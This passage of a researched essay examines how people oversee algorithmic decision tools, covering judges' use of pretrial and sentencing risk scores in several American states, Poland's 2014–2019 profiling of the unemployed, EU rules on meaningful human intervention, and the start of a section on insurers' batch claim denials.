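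In the invented example, the account managers would have done better to override the model openly, because the record would have shown that their own choices led to twice as many sales per call. But an account manager who does this alone risks looking obstructive when her colleagues all seem to comply. The company could reduce that risk by recording whether staff followed the model but not judging them on it. At TelCo, account managers distorted their CRM entries largely because those entries affected their targets, their bonuses and how closely their superiors watched them.

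## American courts: risk scores that judges ignore or cite when convenient

American judges have less need to pretend than the telecom account managers did, because risk scores are only advisory and judges can depart from them in open court. Courts use these scores mainly at two points. Within days of an arrest, a judge decides whether to jail the defendant until trial or release him, sometimes on condition that he deposits money as bail. A pretrial score estimates the chance that he will miss a court date or be arrested again if released. After a conviction, a sentencing score estimates the chance that he will offend again.

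According to Stevenson and Doleac (2018), reformers hoped risk scores would make decisions more consistent and limit jail and prison to the most dangerous people. Many reformers openly wanted fewer people behind bars. The 2017 revision of the Model Penal Code, a template for state legislation, urged courts to use scores to find lower-risk defendants who could receive reduced or alternative sentences (*Assessing Risk*, *Judicature*, 2019).

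### What a judge weighs besides risk

The law lets a judge pursue several goals at sentencing, including punishment, and a risk score usually covers only some of them. Suppose two burglars each have a 30% chance of reoffending. One took tools from an empty shed, and the other tied up an elderly householder. They get the same score, but hardly anyone would give them the same sentence.

In the large mid-Atlantic city studied in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023), bail judges may consider only the risk that a defendant will fail to appear or be arrested again. Even so, pretrial scores can leave out facts that judges care about. In *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (Esthappan, 2024), 27 judges in four large urban courts described how they used the scores. One complained that the scores omitted juvenile records, victims and weapons.

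Judges also fear blame. Several told Esthappan that they dreaded releasing a defendant who then hurt someone and made the news. They described no similar scrutiny for needlessly jailing a low-risk defendant.

Fear of blame can lead a judge to jail more defendants even when she agrees with the score about their risk. In a hypothetical example, she counts 1 penalty point for jailing someone who would have behaved and 3 for releasing someone who misbehaves. If p is the chance that a defendant misbehaves when released, she minimises her expected penalty by releasing him when 3p is less than 1 − p, or p is below 25%. If the headlines and harder re-election that follow a bad release add 6 points, she releases him only when 9p is less than 1 − p, or p is below 10%. Defendants between 10% and 25% now stay in jail, even if the score measures p perfectly.

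### Kentucky: a change that faded

In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), Stevenson could find virtually no existing evidence on how using these tools affected incarceration, crime or racial disparities. She studied Kentucky, which had made pretrial risk assessment mandatory. According to The Intercept (2020), she found that the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the following months, and rose most among those the tool rated low or moderate risk. But judges "were going back to their prior ways," Stevenson said, and by the beginning of 2016 more than half of that increase had disappeared.

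A comparison over several years cannot rule out other causes, such as a change in the kinds of cases reaching court. But Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* shows that the recommendations did influence Kentucky's judges at first. Before June 2011, judges saw risk scores without recommendations, according to *Algorithmic Help* in the newsletter Plausibly Exogenous (2023). From then on they also received recommendations, but only for defendants who scored below a cut-off. Albright used this change to separate the effect of the recommendation from that of the score, and found that recommending leniency raised lenient decisions by 30 to 40% in marginal cases.

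The judges already had the scores, so they probably learned little more about the defendants from the recommendation. Albright suggests that it reduced their liability for mistakes. In the invented example, a recommendation that halved the 6 points of blame would raise the judge's cut-off from 10% to about 14%.

*Ghosting the Machine* (Pruss, 2023) summarises an earlier paper by Albright, which found that Kentucky judges ignored recommendations of leniency more often for Black defendants than for similar White ones. Racial disparities in release therefore grew, and the total number of releases did not rise in the end. Releases without bail can rise without increasing total releases, because some of those defendants would previously have paid bail and gone home anyway.

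### Virginia: scores that moved sentences but not the total

Virginia judges see a risk score when they sentence people for some felonies. In a talk on early results, Doleac (2019) reported that defendants who scored just above the "low-risk" cut-off were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to go to jail or prison than those just below it. These two groups are nearly alike, so the label itself must have caused most of the difference. In a working paper from the same year, Stevenson and Doleac found that defendants with higher scores received longer sentences and those with lower scores received shorter ones.

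Yet the published version, *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024), reports no detectable gain in public safety and no detectable fall in incarceration. Opposite changes can cancel out, so an unchanged total doesn't show that judges ignored the scores. If 500 low scorers each serve two months less and 500 high scorers each serve two months more, the total time served stays the same.

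The judges also departed from the recommendations systematically, which Stevenson and Doleac read as a sign that the judges had other objectives. Pruss reports that following the recommendations strictly would have lengthened young people's sentences. Youth raises a risk score because young people reoffend more often, but it is also a common reason for mercy. Judges also gave Black defendants harsher sentences than others with the same score, which is harder to defend.

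### Sixty-two bail judges and an algorithm

The city that Angelova and colleagues studied gives bail judges a single legal goal, which makes it a good place to test whether overrides help. Judges receive a report with a recommendation to release or detain the defendant and two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest. They generally decide from this report before the hearing, which usually lasts less than five minutes. In the 37,855 cases the researchers analysed, from October 2016 to March 2020, judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain, or 18% overall.

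The researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate, because comparing a strict judge with a lenient algorithm would confuse skill with strictness. Suppose a judge releases 800 of 1,000 defendants, and 17% of those released miss court or face a new arrest. If the rate for the 800 with the lowest risk scores would have been 14%, her choices raised it by 3 percentage points. A judge who only wanted to jail more people could still follow the algorithm's ranking, and her rate of missed court dates and new arrests would then equal the algorithm's.

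But some of those 800 low scorers were held in jail, so nobody knows how they would have behaved if released. Child-welfare agencies face the same problem, known as selective labels. The researchers could estimate the misconduct rate for the whole group because the rota assigned judges to cases almost at random. If judges who release 80% of low scorers see a misconduct rate of 12%, and judges who release 90% see 13%, extending the trend to 100% gives an estimate of 14%.

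By this method, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and the other 10% did better. On average, the judges' decisions raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points. An estimated 69% of judges did worse than they would have by choosing at random, but this estimate has a standard error of 14 points, so the true share could be under half.

Angelova and colleagues also estimate that releasing everyone would have produced a misconduct rate of 14.7% among those released, compared with the actual 15.9%. Total misconduct, meaning missed court dates or arrests, would still have risen from about 13 to about 15 cases per 100 defendants, because the judges had released only 83% of them. Another 17 people per 100 defendants would have been at home before trial.

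The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and for defendants with similar records. They seem to have made better use of facts the algorithm did not have. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the weaker judges gave more to demographic factors such as race. The better judges also ordered supervision and drug or alcohol conditions more often. The weaker judges set money bail more often, although the report had no information on what a defendant could afford.

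After a defendant in an unrelated case was arrested for a serious violent crime while awaiting trial, judges released fewer people over their next four shifts. The release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points among the weaker judges and rose by 0.2 among the better ones. Each estimate has a standard error of 2.2, so the difference between the two groups is not quite statistically significant by the usual standard. Still, fear of blame explains a sudden fall after somebody else's alleged crime better than new knowledge about the defendants does.

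The researchers also tested whether the weaker judges had other goals. The result barely changed when they weighted offences by their cost to society, and most judges still did worse within every group by race, age, education and seriousness of charge. These checks would not detect a judge who released a riskier defendant because the defendant had children to look after. The law in this city forbids that reasoning, so the researchers can fairly count such a release as a worse decision by the legal standard, though not everyone would call it a mistake.

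### Pennsylvania: a tool that few judges noticed

In 2010 Pennsylvania's legislature ordered its sentencing commission to develop a risk tool. The commission's Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument went into use in July 2020. It adds up points for age, sex, previous convictions and similar facts to predict whether someone will be convicted again within three years of leaving prison.

Pruss interviewed 23 judges and officials, including 15 judges in five counties. Judges called the tool "useless", "worthless" and "a waste of time". Only two consulted it regularly, and neither could remember it changing a decision. One judge could not believe that the county had such a tool and telephoned a supervisor during the interview. Only 17% of the judges Pruss approached agreed to talk. They were probably more interested in risk tools than other judges were, so use among all judges may have been even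 lower. The commission's own figures also show no corresponding change in judges' behaviour.

Psychologists often attribute such behaviour to algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on algorithms people don't trust. Pruss thinks this explains little here, because most of the judges supported risk assessment at some stage of a case and many wanted more data. She points instead to three features of the organisation.

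The commission had received more than 100 public comments on the tool, overwhelmingly negative. Critics said it would entrench racial bias, and the commission removed the most disputed parts one by one. The final version does not show judges a score. If the tool rates a defendant as low or high risk, a box on the sentencing form reads "Additional Information", which suggests that the judge order a background report before sentencing. For everyone else, the box reads "NA".

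Counties, however, already had settled practices for ordering these reports. Some judges ordered one after every trial and others almost never did. Nearly half of the judges found the reports unhelpful because they could learn the same things by talking to the defendant. The tool was therefore aimed at a decision that judges did not want to change and that rarely affected the sentence.

Training also went badly. The pandemic disrupted the commission's information campaign, and many judges did not know where on the form to look. One judge was attending an online training session in the background while Pruss interviewed them.

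This is adoption without use, much as Meyer and Rowan would predict. The state can say it has met its legal mandate while sentencing goes on as before. The case is weaker evidence about risk scores in general, because the box the judges ignored gave them almost no information.

Resistance elsewhere has been more active. *Algorithms in practice* (Christin, 2017) compared criminal courts with web newsrooms and found that people in both limited the effect of algorithms on their work by delaying or avoiding their use (foot-dragging), manipulating them to get the results they wanted (gaming), and criticising them openly. Later work by Christin and Sarah Brayne, which Pruss discusses, traces such resistance to fears of losing skills and of surveillance by managers. Nobody in Pennsylvania was using the tool to monitor judges, which may be why judges could neglect it without gaming it.

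### Citing the score after the decision

The judges Esthappan studied knew about the risk scores and often mentioned them. Between July 2022 and July 2023, Esthappan interviewed 27 of the 61 judges who handled pretrial hearings in the four courts, and spent 50 hours observing one of the courts. Hearings there often began with a statement that a "statistically validated risk assessment" would guide the day's decisions. Judges cited a score when it supported what they wanted to do, and otherwise said "despite the [risk score]" and gave a brief reason of their own.

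One judge, whom Esthappan calls Judge Hall, admitted that he sometimes used the score to justify a release that a victim opposed. Judge Garcia overrode both high and low scores. She described dismissing a high score for a 62-year-old with a tenth of a gram of crack because the score reflected a long criminal history. In court, Esthappan watched her interrupt a lawyer who was citing a low score and order his client's detention because the client had carried a gun with an extended magazine.

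The scores also saved time. Some judges got each file only when the clerk called the case. Judge Brown said when a score was high, he looked for the cause and decided whether he agreed. But if he had just rushed into court, he might go straight to the number because "I don't have time to go through all the file". Others relied on the score mainly when it was very high or very low, as Douglas County's caseworkers did. Judge Miller thought judges should follow the tool for defendants they were going to release anyway.

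These are judges' own accounts, and people who have to justify decisions in public may make their reasoning sound tidier than it was. The admissions are more convincing, because a judge gains little by saying he hadn't read the file.

### Telling three behaviours apart

A judge may ignore the score, cite it after deciding, or follow it without reading the case. In a national survey by DeMichele and colleagues, which Esthappan cites, 79% of judges said they always or often decided in line with the tool's recommendations. Judges could report this much agreement whichever of the three they did.

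An experimenter could separate the behaviours by giving judges trial files and changing one thing at a time.

| What the judge does | Recommendation changes, same facts | An important fact outside the score changes | What she says about the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | Same decision | Decision may change | Little or nothing |
| Cites it after deciding | Same decision | Decision may change | Invokes it if it agrees, explains it away if not |
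| Follows it unread | Decision changes | Same decision | Repeats it, with little about the case |
| Weighs it | Decision changes in close cases | Decision may change | Sets it against particular facts |

Judges risk no blame for their decisions on trial files, so courts would also need evidence from real cases. Some can come from comparing decisions on either side of a cut-off. In the mid-Atlantic city, the release rate dropped by nearly 14 percentage points where the recommendation switched from release to detain, so the judges as a group were not ignoring it, though they overrode more than half of the recommendations to detain. Transcripts could help to identify judges who cite the score to justify a decision they have already made. A judge is probably doing this if she mentions the score in nine out of ten cases where it supports her decision and in two out of ten where it doesn't.

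Albright's result suggests that a judge may release someone only because she can cite the recommendation, so a recommendation she cites for protection can still change her decision. To detect this, a court could show the judge some recommendations privately and put others on the public record. If only the public ones changed her decisions, she would be responding to the protection they gave her rather than to the information in them.

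Court records can also mislead because a judge who appears to follow the algorithm may be following a score or recommendation that other people have altered. For *Overriding (In)justice*, Riley (2024) interviewed 74 people who work in or around pretrial services, most of them in Virginia. The officers who calculate the scores can formally override a recommendation if they give a written reason, but some also shape the inputs without leaving a record. For example, an officer has to decide whether someone with informal work counts as employed. Some officers suspected that jail staff falsely reported that defendants had declined an interview so that the staff wouldn't have to arrange one.

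In New Jersey, it is unclear what an override means, because a judge who departs from the risk score may be doing exactly what the legislature intended. *Risk Roulette* (Robson, 2024) explains that judges there receive a risk score and a separate release recommendation. For certain crimes, the recommendation must be "No Release" whatever the score. The law also requires judges to weigh the arguments of prosecutors and defence lawyers, who attack or defend the tool depending on which helps their case.

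### Is it right for judges to resist?

At sentencing, a judge who simply followed a risk score would neglect the other goals the law allows her to pursue. About half of the judges Pruss interviewed worried that the tool left out the defendant's humanity, and a formerly incarcerated man who advised on the study shared that worry. Judges' resistance to the tool has also spared some people harm. In Pennsylvania a background report can take 60 days or more, so a judge who followed the tool's suggestion to order one for a low-risk defendant might have kept him in jail for longer than his sentence.

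Pruss, who discloses that she campaigns against such technology, goes further and argues for abolishing these tools. She says they are expensive and have not shown good results, whereas measures such as ending cash bail do not depend on each judge's cooperation. Her evidence fits Pennsylvania well but fits Kentucky and Virginia less well, because judges there did change their decisions, although the benefits faded or cancelled out.

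The case against judges resisting risk scores is strongest at bail. Angelova and colleagues estimate that automating bail decisions while keeping release rates the same would prevent about 300 cases of pretrial misconduct a year in one city. Judges may not notice that they are doing worse than the algorithm. Seven of the 15 judges in Pennsylvania said that they were better at sentencing than other judges, and a common view was that risk tools were mainly useful for inexperienced judges. Among the bail judges, years of experience were not significantly related to performance. Judges who resist the scores to avoid blame also tend to keep people in jail, because being harsher than the score recommends does them no political harm.

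One judge in ten improved on the algorithm, so removing every judge's discretion would lose what those judges know. Angelova and colleagues suggest teaching the others to focus on the facts that the better judges use. A court could not easily reserve discretion for the best judges, because the estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to rank them reliably.

In *Judging Risk*, Garrett and Monahan (2020) argue that risk assessment will not reduce mass incarceration unless judges and lawmakers regulate how courts use it. Selective citation of scores seems a good place to start, because it is hard to defend at either stage. A judge who openly rejects a score because the case involved a loaded gun gives a reason that the defence can dispute and a higher court can review. If she cites a score that played no part in her decision, the defence will argue about the score and leave her real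 reason unchallenged.

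## Polish job centres: clerks and the profiling of the unemployed

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used a computer system to sort unemployed people into three groups. Clerks hardly ever rejected its results, unlike American judges, who often reject risk scores in open court. In the system's first six months, clerks accepted 99.4% of its results. Much of this was probably rubber-stamping, but the clerks also chose many of the answers from which the system calculated its results, and some chose them with a particular result in mind.

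### Twenty-four questions and three profiles

Anyone who registered as unemployed had an interview with a clerk, who completed a 24-question form on a computer. The software filled in eight answers from the registration file, including age, sex, education, disability and time out of work. The clerk answered the other 16 questions by choosing from fixed lists, though the questions sounded open-ended to the person being interviewed. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2018) reports that the labour ministry advised clerks to hide the lists because it feared people would give false answers to get more help.

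Each answer earned between 0 and 8 points, and more points meant lower "employability". The software added up the points separately for distance from the labour market and readiness to work, then multiplied each sum by a coefficient. *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2020) gives a slightly simpler account, with a single total of up to 155 points. A total of up to 22 put a person in the first profile, 23 to 59 in the second, and 60 or more in the third.

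The profile determined what help a person could apply for. The shares in the table come from Niklas, in *Profiling the unemployed*.

| Profile | Share of the unemployed | Help available |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2% | Mainly job placement, with training or a business grant in "justified" cases |
| Second | 65% | Job placement, careers advice, training, apprenticeships, business grants, subsidised jobs |
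| Third | 33% | Outsourced services and two optional programmes, which few job centres offered |

The third profile's one advantage was that people in it kept the free health insurance that comes with registering as unemployed in Poland, without having to look for work. People in the second profile could lose it if they refused to cooperate. Someone too ill to work might therefore have preferred the third profile, but it offered almost no options to people who wanted training. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska estimate that the lack of help may have affected 300,000 to 400,000 people a year.

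This example shows how the real points added up for an invented applicant. She is 52, lives in a remote village and wants to keep her health insurance. All her other answers score zero.

| Circumstance or answer | Points |
|---|---|
| Aged 50 or over | 5 |
| Female | 1 |
| Education up to lower secondary | 8 |
| Out of work for 24 months or longer | 6 |
| Lives far from potential employers | 5 |
| Registered mainly for health insurance | 4 |
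| Would not have registered if insured another way | 4 |
| Prepared no CV or cover letter in the past month | 4 |
| Thinks the job centre should find her work | 7 |
| Cannot say when she could start | 8 |
| **Total** | **52** |

She gets 25 points for her circumstances alone, enough for the second profile. Her answers bring the total to 52, so she can still apply for training. The clerk then asks what she could do to improve her chances, and she says she would travel two hours to work if the pay covered the fare. Her total stays at 52 if the clerk records that she is willing to commute, but if he records that she is "not prepared to do anything", she gets 8 more points and falls into the third profile.

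The people furthest from a job got the least help, though the points did not measure how much anyone would gain from training. Giving them less could make sense if training did nothing for them, just as a visit would have done little for Ana in the child-welfare example. But Poland's Supreme Audit Office concluded that the lack of support had helped to entrench unemployment among people in the third profile, according to Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021), in *Czy algorytmy wprowadzają w błąd?* ("Are the algorithms misleading?").

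### How the software departed from the law

Under the 2014 statute, each person should get help "appropriate" to her "needs". A ministerial regulation listed 15 factors for job centres to consider but did not specify how much each should count. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur (2025), in *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law*, compared these texts with the questionnaire, its scoring and internal ministry documents. They also interviewed 12 people who had worked on the law or the software.

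Some of the legal criteria became narrower in the software. The regulation mentioned a person's "reasons" for registering, in the plural, but the questionnaire allowed only one main reason. It also gave penalty points to people who wanted health insurance or unemployment benefit, although the law entitled them to the insurance and some of them to the benefit.

In other places the software's criteria were more demanding than the law. The software represented the regulation's "readiness to adapt to labour market requirements" as a list of things a person might do to find work, including moving house, working abroad, commuting more than an hour and a half each way, and working without a contract. The law did not require unemployed people to do any of these, and the labour code requires a written contract for every job.

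The cut-offs between profiles departed furthest from the statute. The ministry adjusted the formula to put 20% of people in the first profile, 60% in the second and 20% in the third. In 2015 it quietly changed the target to 15%, 70% and 15%. Other countries usually build such tools by estimating people's needs or their chances of finding work, but no one had done this in Poland.

Under a quota, a person's profile depends on how other people score as well as on her own situation. The 2015 change would move 5% of the unemployed out of the first profile and 5% out of the third, so one person in ten would get a different profile even though nothing in her life had changed. The ministry expected the change to affect slightly more than a tenth of the unemployed, and described them as "a group of hundreds of thousands of people".

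The quota did not work as planned either. By Niklas's figures, 2% of the unemployed were in the first profile and 33% were in the third, where the share was roughly twice what the ministry intended. One possible reason is that the ministry had tuned the formula on a pilot in 24 job centres, where the people or the interviews may have been unusual. Clerks' choice of answers may also have pushed people into the third profile, but the totals alone can't show this.

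### Who made these choices

Legal scholars have warned that programmers and statisticians gain power when they turn laws into code, because they settle questions that legislators left open. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur found that in Poland, ministry officials made most of these choices, with help from the staff of eight job centres. The team agreed on the questionnaire's questions and the first set of scores through discussion. A statistician joined later to refine the questionnaire and adjust the formula to produce the target shares.

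Most of the code was written before the law, so the team could not have been translating the law into code. Work on profiling began in June 2012, and a first version with scores was ready in January 2013. The ministry opened the legislative process that July and published its draft list of factors on 30 December, about three weeks after the team had finished the questionnaire. One participant recalled that they "did some things a bit in the dark" because the outline of the law was secret.

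Money was one motive for profiling the unemployed. In 2011 fewer than 13% of registered unemployed people received training or similar help, while the law gave priority to groups that made up about 90% of those registered. The software reduced the share of people with priority without a public argument about whom to leave out. The ministry also wanted more control over job centres, which answered to local government and differed in how they chose whom to help.

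Officials and clerks also believed that many people registered only to get health insurance. The ministry had tried to separate insurance from registration, but the finance ministry would not agree. Years later, some members of the team described the algorithm as a way around a bad law they could not change. Such recollections might be unreliable, but the dated drafts and the ministry's reports support them.

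With so little money, the ministry had to ration help, and it could have defended a quota in public. Instead, it asked parliament to approve help according to need and then built software that filled quotas, which is hard to defend. The software's objective was fairly close to what the ministry wanted but far from what the statute set out, and people outside the ministry could not see that gap while the scoring was secret.

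The ministry told critics that the tool was scientific, citing a pilot with 6,605 unemployed people and good results on Cronbach's alpha, a statistic that is high when people's answers to a set of questions rise and fall together. A high alpha is weak evidence that the questions measure the right thing. A form that asked for people's height in centimetres and in inches would score almost perfectly and predict little about their job prospects. Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues concluded that the tool relied on unreliable data, misapplied a psychometric model and fitted its formula to assumptions made in advance.

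### How often clerks changed a profile

The system only recommended a profile, and the clerk could change it. Researchers often say that clerks did so in 0.58% of cases, which is an acceptance rate of 99.4%. Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues trace this figure to ministry data on the first half-year and think that changes probably became more common later. In that half-year, just over half of the clerks did not change a single profile, and in about a third of job centres nobody did. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur put the rate of changes below 4%, without giving a period.

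In 2019 the researchers surveyed one clerk in each of 190 job centres and asked what they did when a result seemed wrong. 18% said they always changed it, 40% usually did, 9% did so half the time, 24% usually left it alone and 9% never changed it. If "usually" means three times in four, these clerks corrected about 58% of the results they thought wrong. Since clerks changed fewer than 4% of profiles, they would have thought the result wrong in fewer than 7% of cases.

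This calculation is rough because the survey and the override rate may cover different years. Still, 7% is surprisingly little disagreement with a tool that many job centres disliked. The clerks may have described better habits than they had, or dealt with some disagreements before the computer produced a result.

### Why clerks rarely said no

Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025), in *How Context Matters*, groups the influences on clerks' oversight into policy, organisational, professional and technological ones. The Polish evidence suggests that clerks had practical reasons to accept a result even when they saw something wrong with it, whereas earlier research on oversight had focused on the mental limits that make people rely too much on computers.

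The ministry gave clerks the final say on profiles, but it also wanted job centres across the country to make the same decisions. A clerk who often changed profiles was using a power the law gave her, but she was also undermining one of the reform's main purposes.

The software discouraged clerks from changing its results. A clerk could accept a result and move on, but to change it she had to type a justification. She also saw a warning, highlighted in green, that the system recorded every change and that the ministry could check these records. She could not see the formula, so she could not easily tell why a result looked odd.

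Job centres were short of staff and time. In 2014 there were 234 unemployed people for each clerk of this kind. The average interview that December lasted 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds for each of the 16 questions the clerk had to answer. In 2015, 69% of interviews took four minutes or less. Many took place in shared offices, where people may have been reluctant to mention illness or debt. Clerks also feared trouble with their supervisors if somebody later questioned a change, according to *Poland*, a 2019 article by Niklas for AlgorithmWatch, a group that monitors automated decisions.

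Some clerks thought that most people in the third profile wanted only health insurance, so sending them away with an appointment months later seemed sensible. One told Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska that she did not have to "take care of them" and had more time for people she could help. Job centres also earned bonuses for getting people into work, and one manager admitted to "picking raisins", or giving training to motivated people in the first profile. These people were sure to attend, and job centres thought them more likely than people in the second profile to find work afterwards.

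These reasons overlap, and no experiment has measured their separate effects. Removing the requirement to type a justification might have led clerks to change more profiles, but it might have made little difference in an office where interviews lasted four minutes.

### Choosing the answers instead of the profile

A clerk who wanted a different result could change the information entered into the computer. Some of these changes were unavoidable because the listed answers did not cover everyone's circumstances. One question about obstacles to finding work offered 22 possible answers, but they did not include homelessness or a criminal record.

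Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska found that clerks profiled homeless people in three ways. Some chose the nearest available answer, such as "too much competition" if they thought the lack of an address put employers off. Others asked further questions until they found a listed problem, such as poor health. Both approaches tried to describe the person's situation with the limited answers available. Other clerks decided the result in advance and made sure the person ended up in the third profile regardless of the points.

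Clerks also skipped questions when they thought they knew the answer, and explained difficult ones in their own words. They had to decide whether an answer like "yes, if the pay is good" counted as yes. Niklas reports that some adjusted the profile to what the unemployed person wanted. Others treated the result as one part of a wider assessment, and many let the computer's result decide.

*When a Human Says "No" to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) describes such practices as invisible ways of working around the algorithm. A count of overrides misses them. If clerks override 6 results in 1,000 and change another 100 by choosing the answers, the acceptance rate is still 99.4%, although clerks determined 106 of the outcomes. Nobody knows how many outcomes clerks change this way, but an auditor could get some idea by comparing clerks who see similar people. If one clerk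 records "not prepared to do anything" for 5% of them and another for 30%, the difference probably comes from the clerks.

A clerk who steered the answers could help or harm an unemployed person, who had little chance of finding out which because she could not see what the clerk ticked. The law also gave her no way to appeal against the profile. An open override would have left a written reason, but the ministry made overrides awkward, which encouraged clerks to use their judgment where nobody could check it. Virginia's pretrial officers could similarly shape a defendant's score without leaving a record.

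Clerks almost always accepted the profiling results, but many people in the job centres thought little of the system. AlgorithmWatch reports that in the official evaluation, 44% of job centres said profiling was useless in their daily work and 80% wanted it changed. GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019) attributes the 44% to a ministry analysis but describes it as a share of staff.

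### Why the system ended

The ministry refused to publish the scoring because it expected people to game it. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group, went to court and won in April 2016. The judges treated the algorithm as public information because it affected how the state distributed services. AlgorithmWatch reports that publication helped some people manipulate their results, as the ministry had feared. Publication also let researchers compare the scoring with the law.

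The Human Rights Commissioner, Poland's ombudsman, challenged the system before the Constitutional Tribunal, which ruled in 2018 that a statute, not just a minister's regulation, had to specify what personal data the tool used. The Supreme Audit Office separately found that the system was ineffective and that excluding people in the third profile was discriminatory. Single mothers, disabled people and rural residents were more likely to be placed in that profile. The government then abolished profiling, which ended by December 2019.

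The constitutional objection was mostly about procedure. Parliament could have resolved it by moving the list of data into the statute, but as Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur point out, the software would still have departed from the law. The Tribunal did not decide whether the clerks' approval was real. Profiling ended because campaigners, auditors and the ombudsman challenged it from outside, and the clerks' power to override it seems to have contributed very little to its end.

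### When European law counts a human decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based *solely* on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly serious effects. Exceptions include cases where national law authorises such decisions and protects the people affected. The GDPR took effect in May 2018, late in the Polish system's period of use, but an older directive contained a similar rule.

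If a human signature were enough to exempt a decision from Article 22, the right would be nearly worthless. Under official guidelines, an organisation therefore cannot avoid the rule by "fabricating human involvement", and oversight must be more than "a token gesture". *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), which quotes these passages, adds that nobody has yet fully defined what makes an intervention meaningful. *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2025) describes meaningful intervention as work done by someone with the competence and authority to change the output.

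Polish clerks had the authority to change the algorithm's result, but it is doubtful that they had the competence, since they could not see the formula and had a few minutes for each person. The acceptance rate alone cannot show whether they assessed the results, but the short interviews and the rule that they had to give reasons only for changing a result suggest that many approvals were token gestures. The clerks' work on the questionnaire was human involvement, but it consisted of choosing the formula's inputs rather than assessing its result.

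In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice made the rule harder to avoid. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, which argued that it only supplied a score and that the lender made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise both the lender and SCHUFA could deny making an automated decision, and the applicant would have no one to ask for an explanation.

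Under this reasoning, how heavily a job centre clerk relied on the score would matter more than whether she clicked "accept". The Polish system looks vulnerable on that test, at least in its first months. But the court did not define "strongly". The case also involved two separate companies, so courts may apply the ruling differently where one public body both calculates the score and makes the decision.

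Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The person overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or override it, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer too readily. Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. High-risk uses include judging eligibility for essential public benefits and services. These duties are now due to apply from December 2027.

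Article 14 of the EU AI Act would improve on the Polish arrangement if regulators strictly enforced its requirement that people can "effectively" oversee a system. A green warning that discourages clerks from changing a result is hard to reconcile with that requirement. But even if the maker provides an override button, a manual and a training course, the clerk may still have only four minutes. The Act might not have covered the Polish system at all, because its preamble excludes software that only applies rules written by people, even though a crude points system can do as much damage as a sophisticated model.

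### Green's objection to human oversight

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 policy documents from around the world and argues that rules requiring human oversight can make matters worse. If people cannot oversee algorithms as required, the rules give false reassurance. A government can adopt a flawed tool on the grounds that a person always makes the final decision. When something goes wrong, the agency and the company that sold the tool can blame that person, who often had little power to prevent it.

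The Polish case fits much of this argument. Because clerks had the final say, the ministry could call the tool advisory, although clerks accepted nearly all of its results at first. Even an ideal clerk could have corrected only individual cases. She could not have changed a quota she probably did not know about, and anyone she moved into the second profile would have competed for the same limited money.

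The objection is weaker as a general claim about human judgment. Child-welfare screeners in Allegheny County were less likely to follow scores that a fault had made wrong, and staff at an American chain of car-parts shops raised profits by adjusting forecasts. In both cases people had useful information that the software lacked. Green leaves room for such cases by proposing that agencies provide evidence that a particular form of oversight works.

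Green would make the institution, rather than the individual, the main safeguard. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that its planned human oversight works. The public would then review the agency's justification and evidence, and a democratic body would have to approve them. The Polish ministry would have had to explain why it had never estimated anyone's needs, and people would have learned about the 20–60–20 split during the public review.

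The review would have to cover the scoring as well as the law. Poland held a public consultation on the statute, but the consultation told people almost nothing about the tool because the questions and points were secret. A ministry could also present weak evidence as science, as the Polish ministry did with Cronbach's alpha, so the reviewers would need their own statisticians. And a majority might knowingly approve a harsh quota, which would make the policy more legitimate but would help little for someone in the third profile.

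Approval before adoption would also have missed the 2015 quota change, which came after parliament had finished its work. Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, argues for continuous and rigorous checks on whether human control is effective, and warns that oversight without them may worsen the effect on people. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's data-protection watchdog, has moved in a similar direction. Its 2025 report sets out practical safeguards and common false assumptions about oversight, according to a summary by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, *EDPS Publishes Report on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025).

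The two proposals work better together. Regular checks for unexamined approval would have shown whether clerks were catching mistakes, but not whether the quota was fair. A public review could have dealt with the quota if the ministry had been required to seek approval again whenever it moved the cut-offs.

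## Health insurers: claims denied in batches under a doctor's name

Doctors at Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers, spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim they rejected through a system called PxDx, according to internal documents that ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on in 2023. Polish clerks, by comparison, spent about five minutes with each unemployed person before they accepted the computer's result. Later in 2023, families sued another insurer, UnitedHealth, over nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long an elderly patient will need care after leaving hospital. In both insurance cases, patients had reason to expect a medical professional to make the decision.

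### From a pair of codes to a letter

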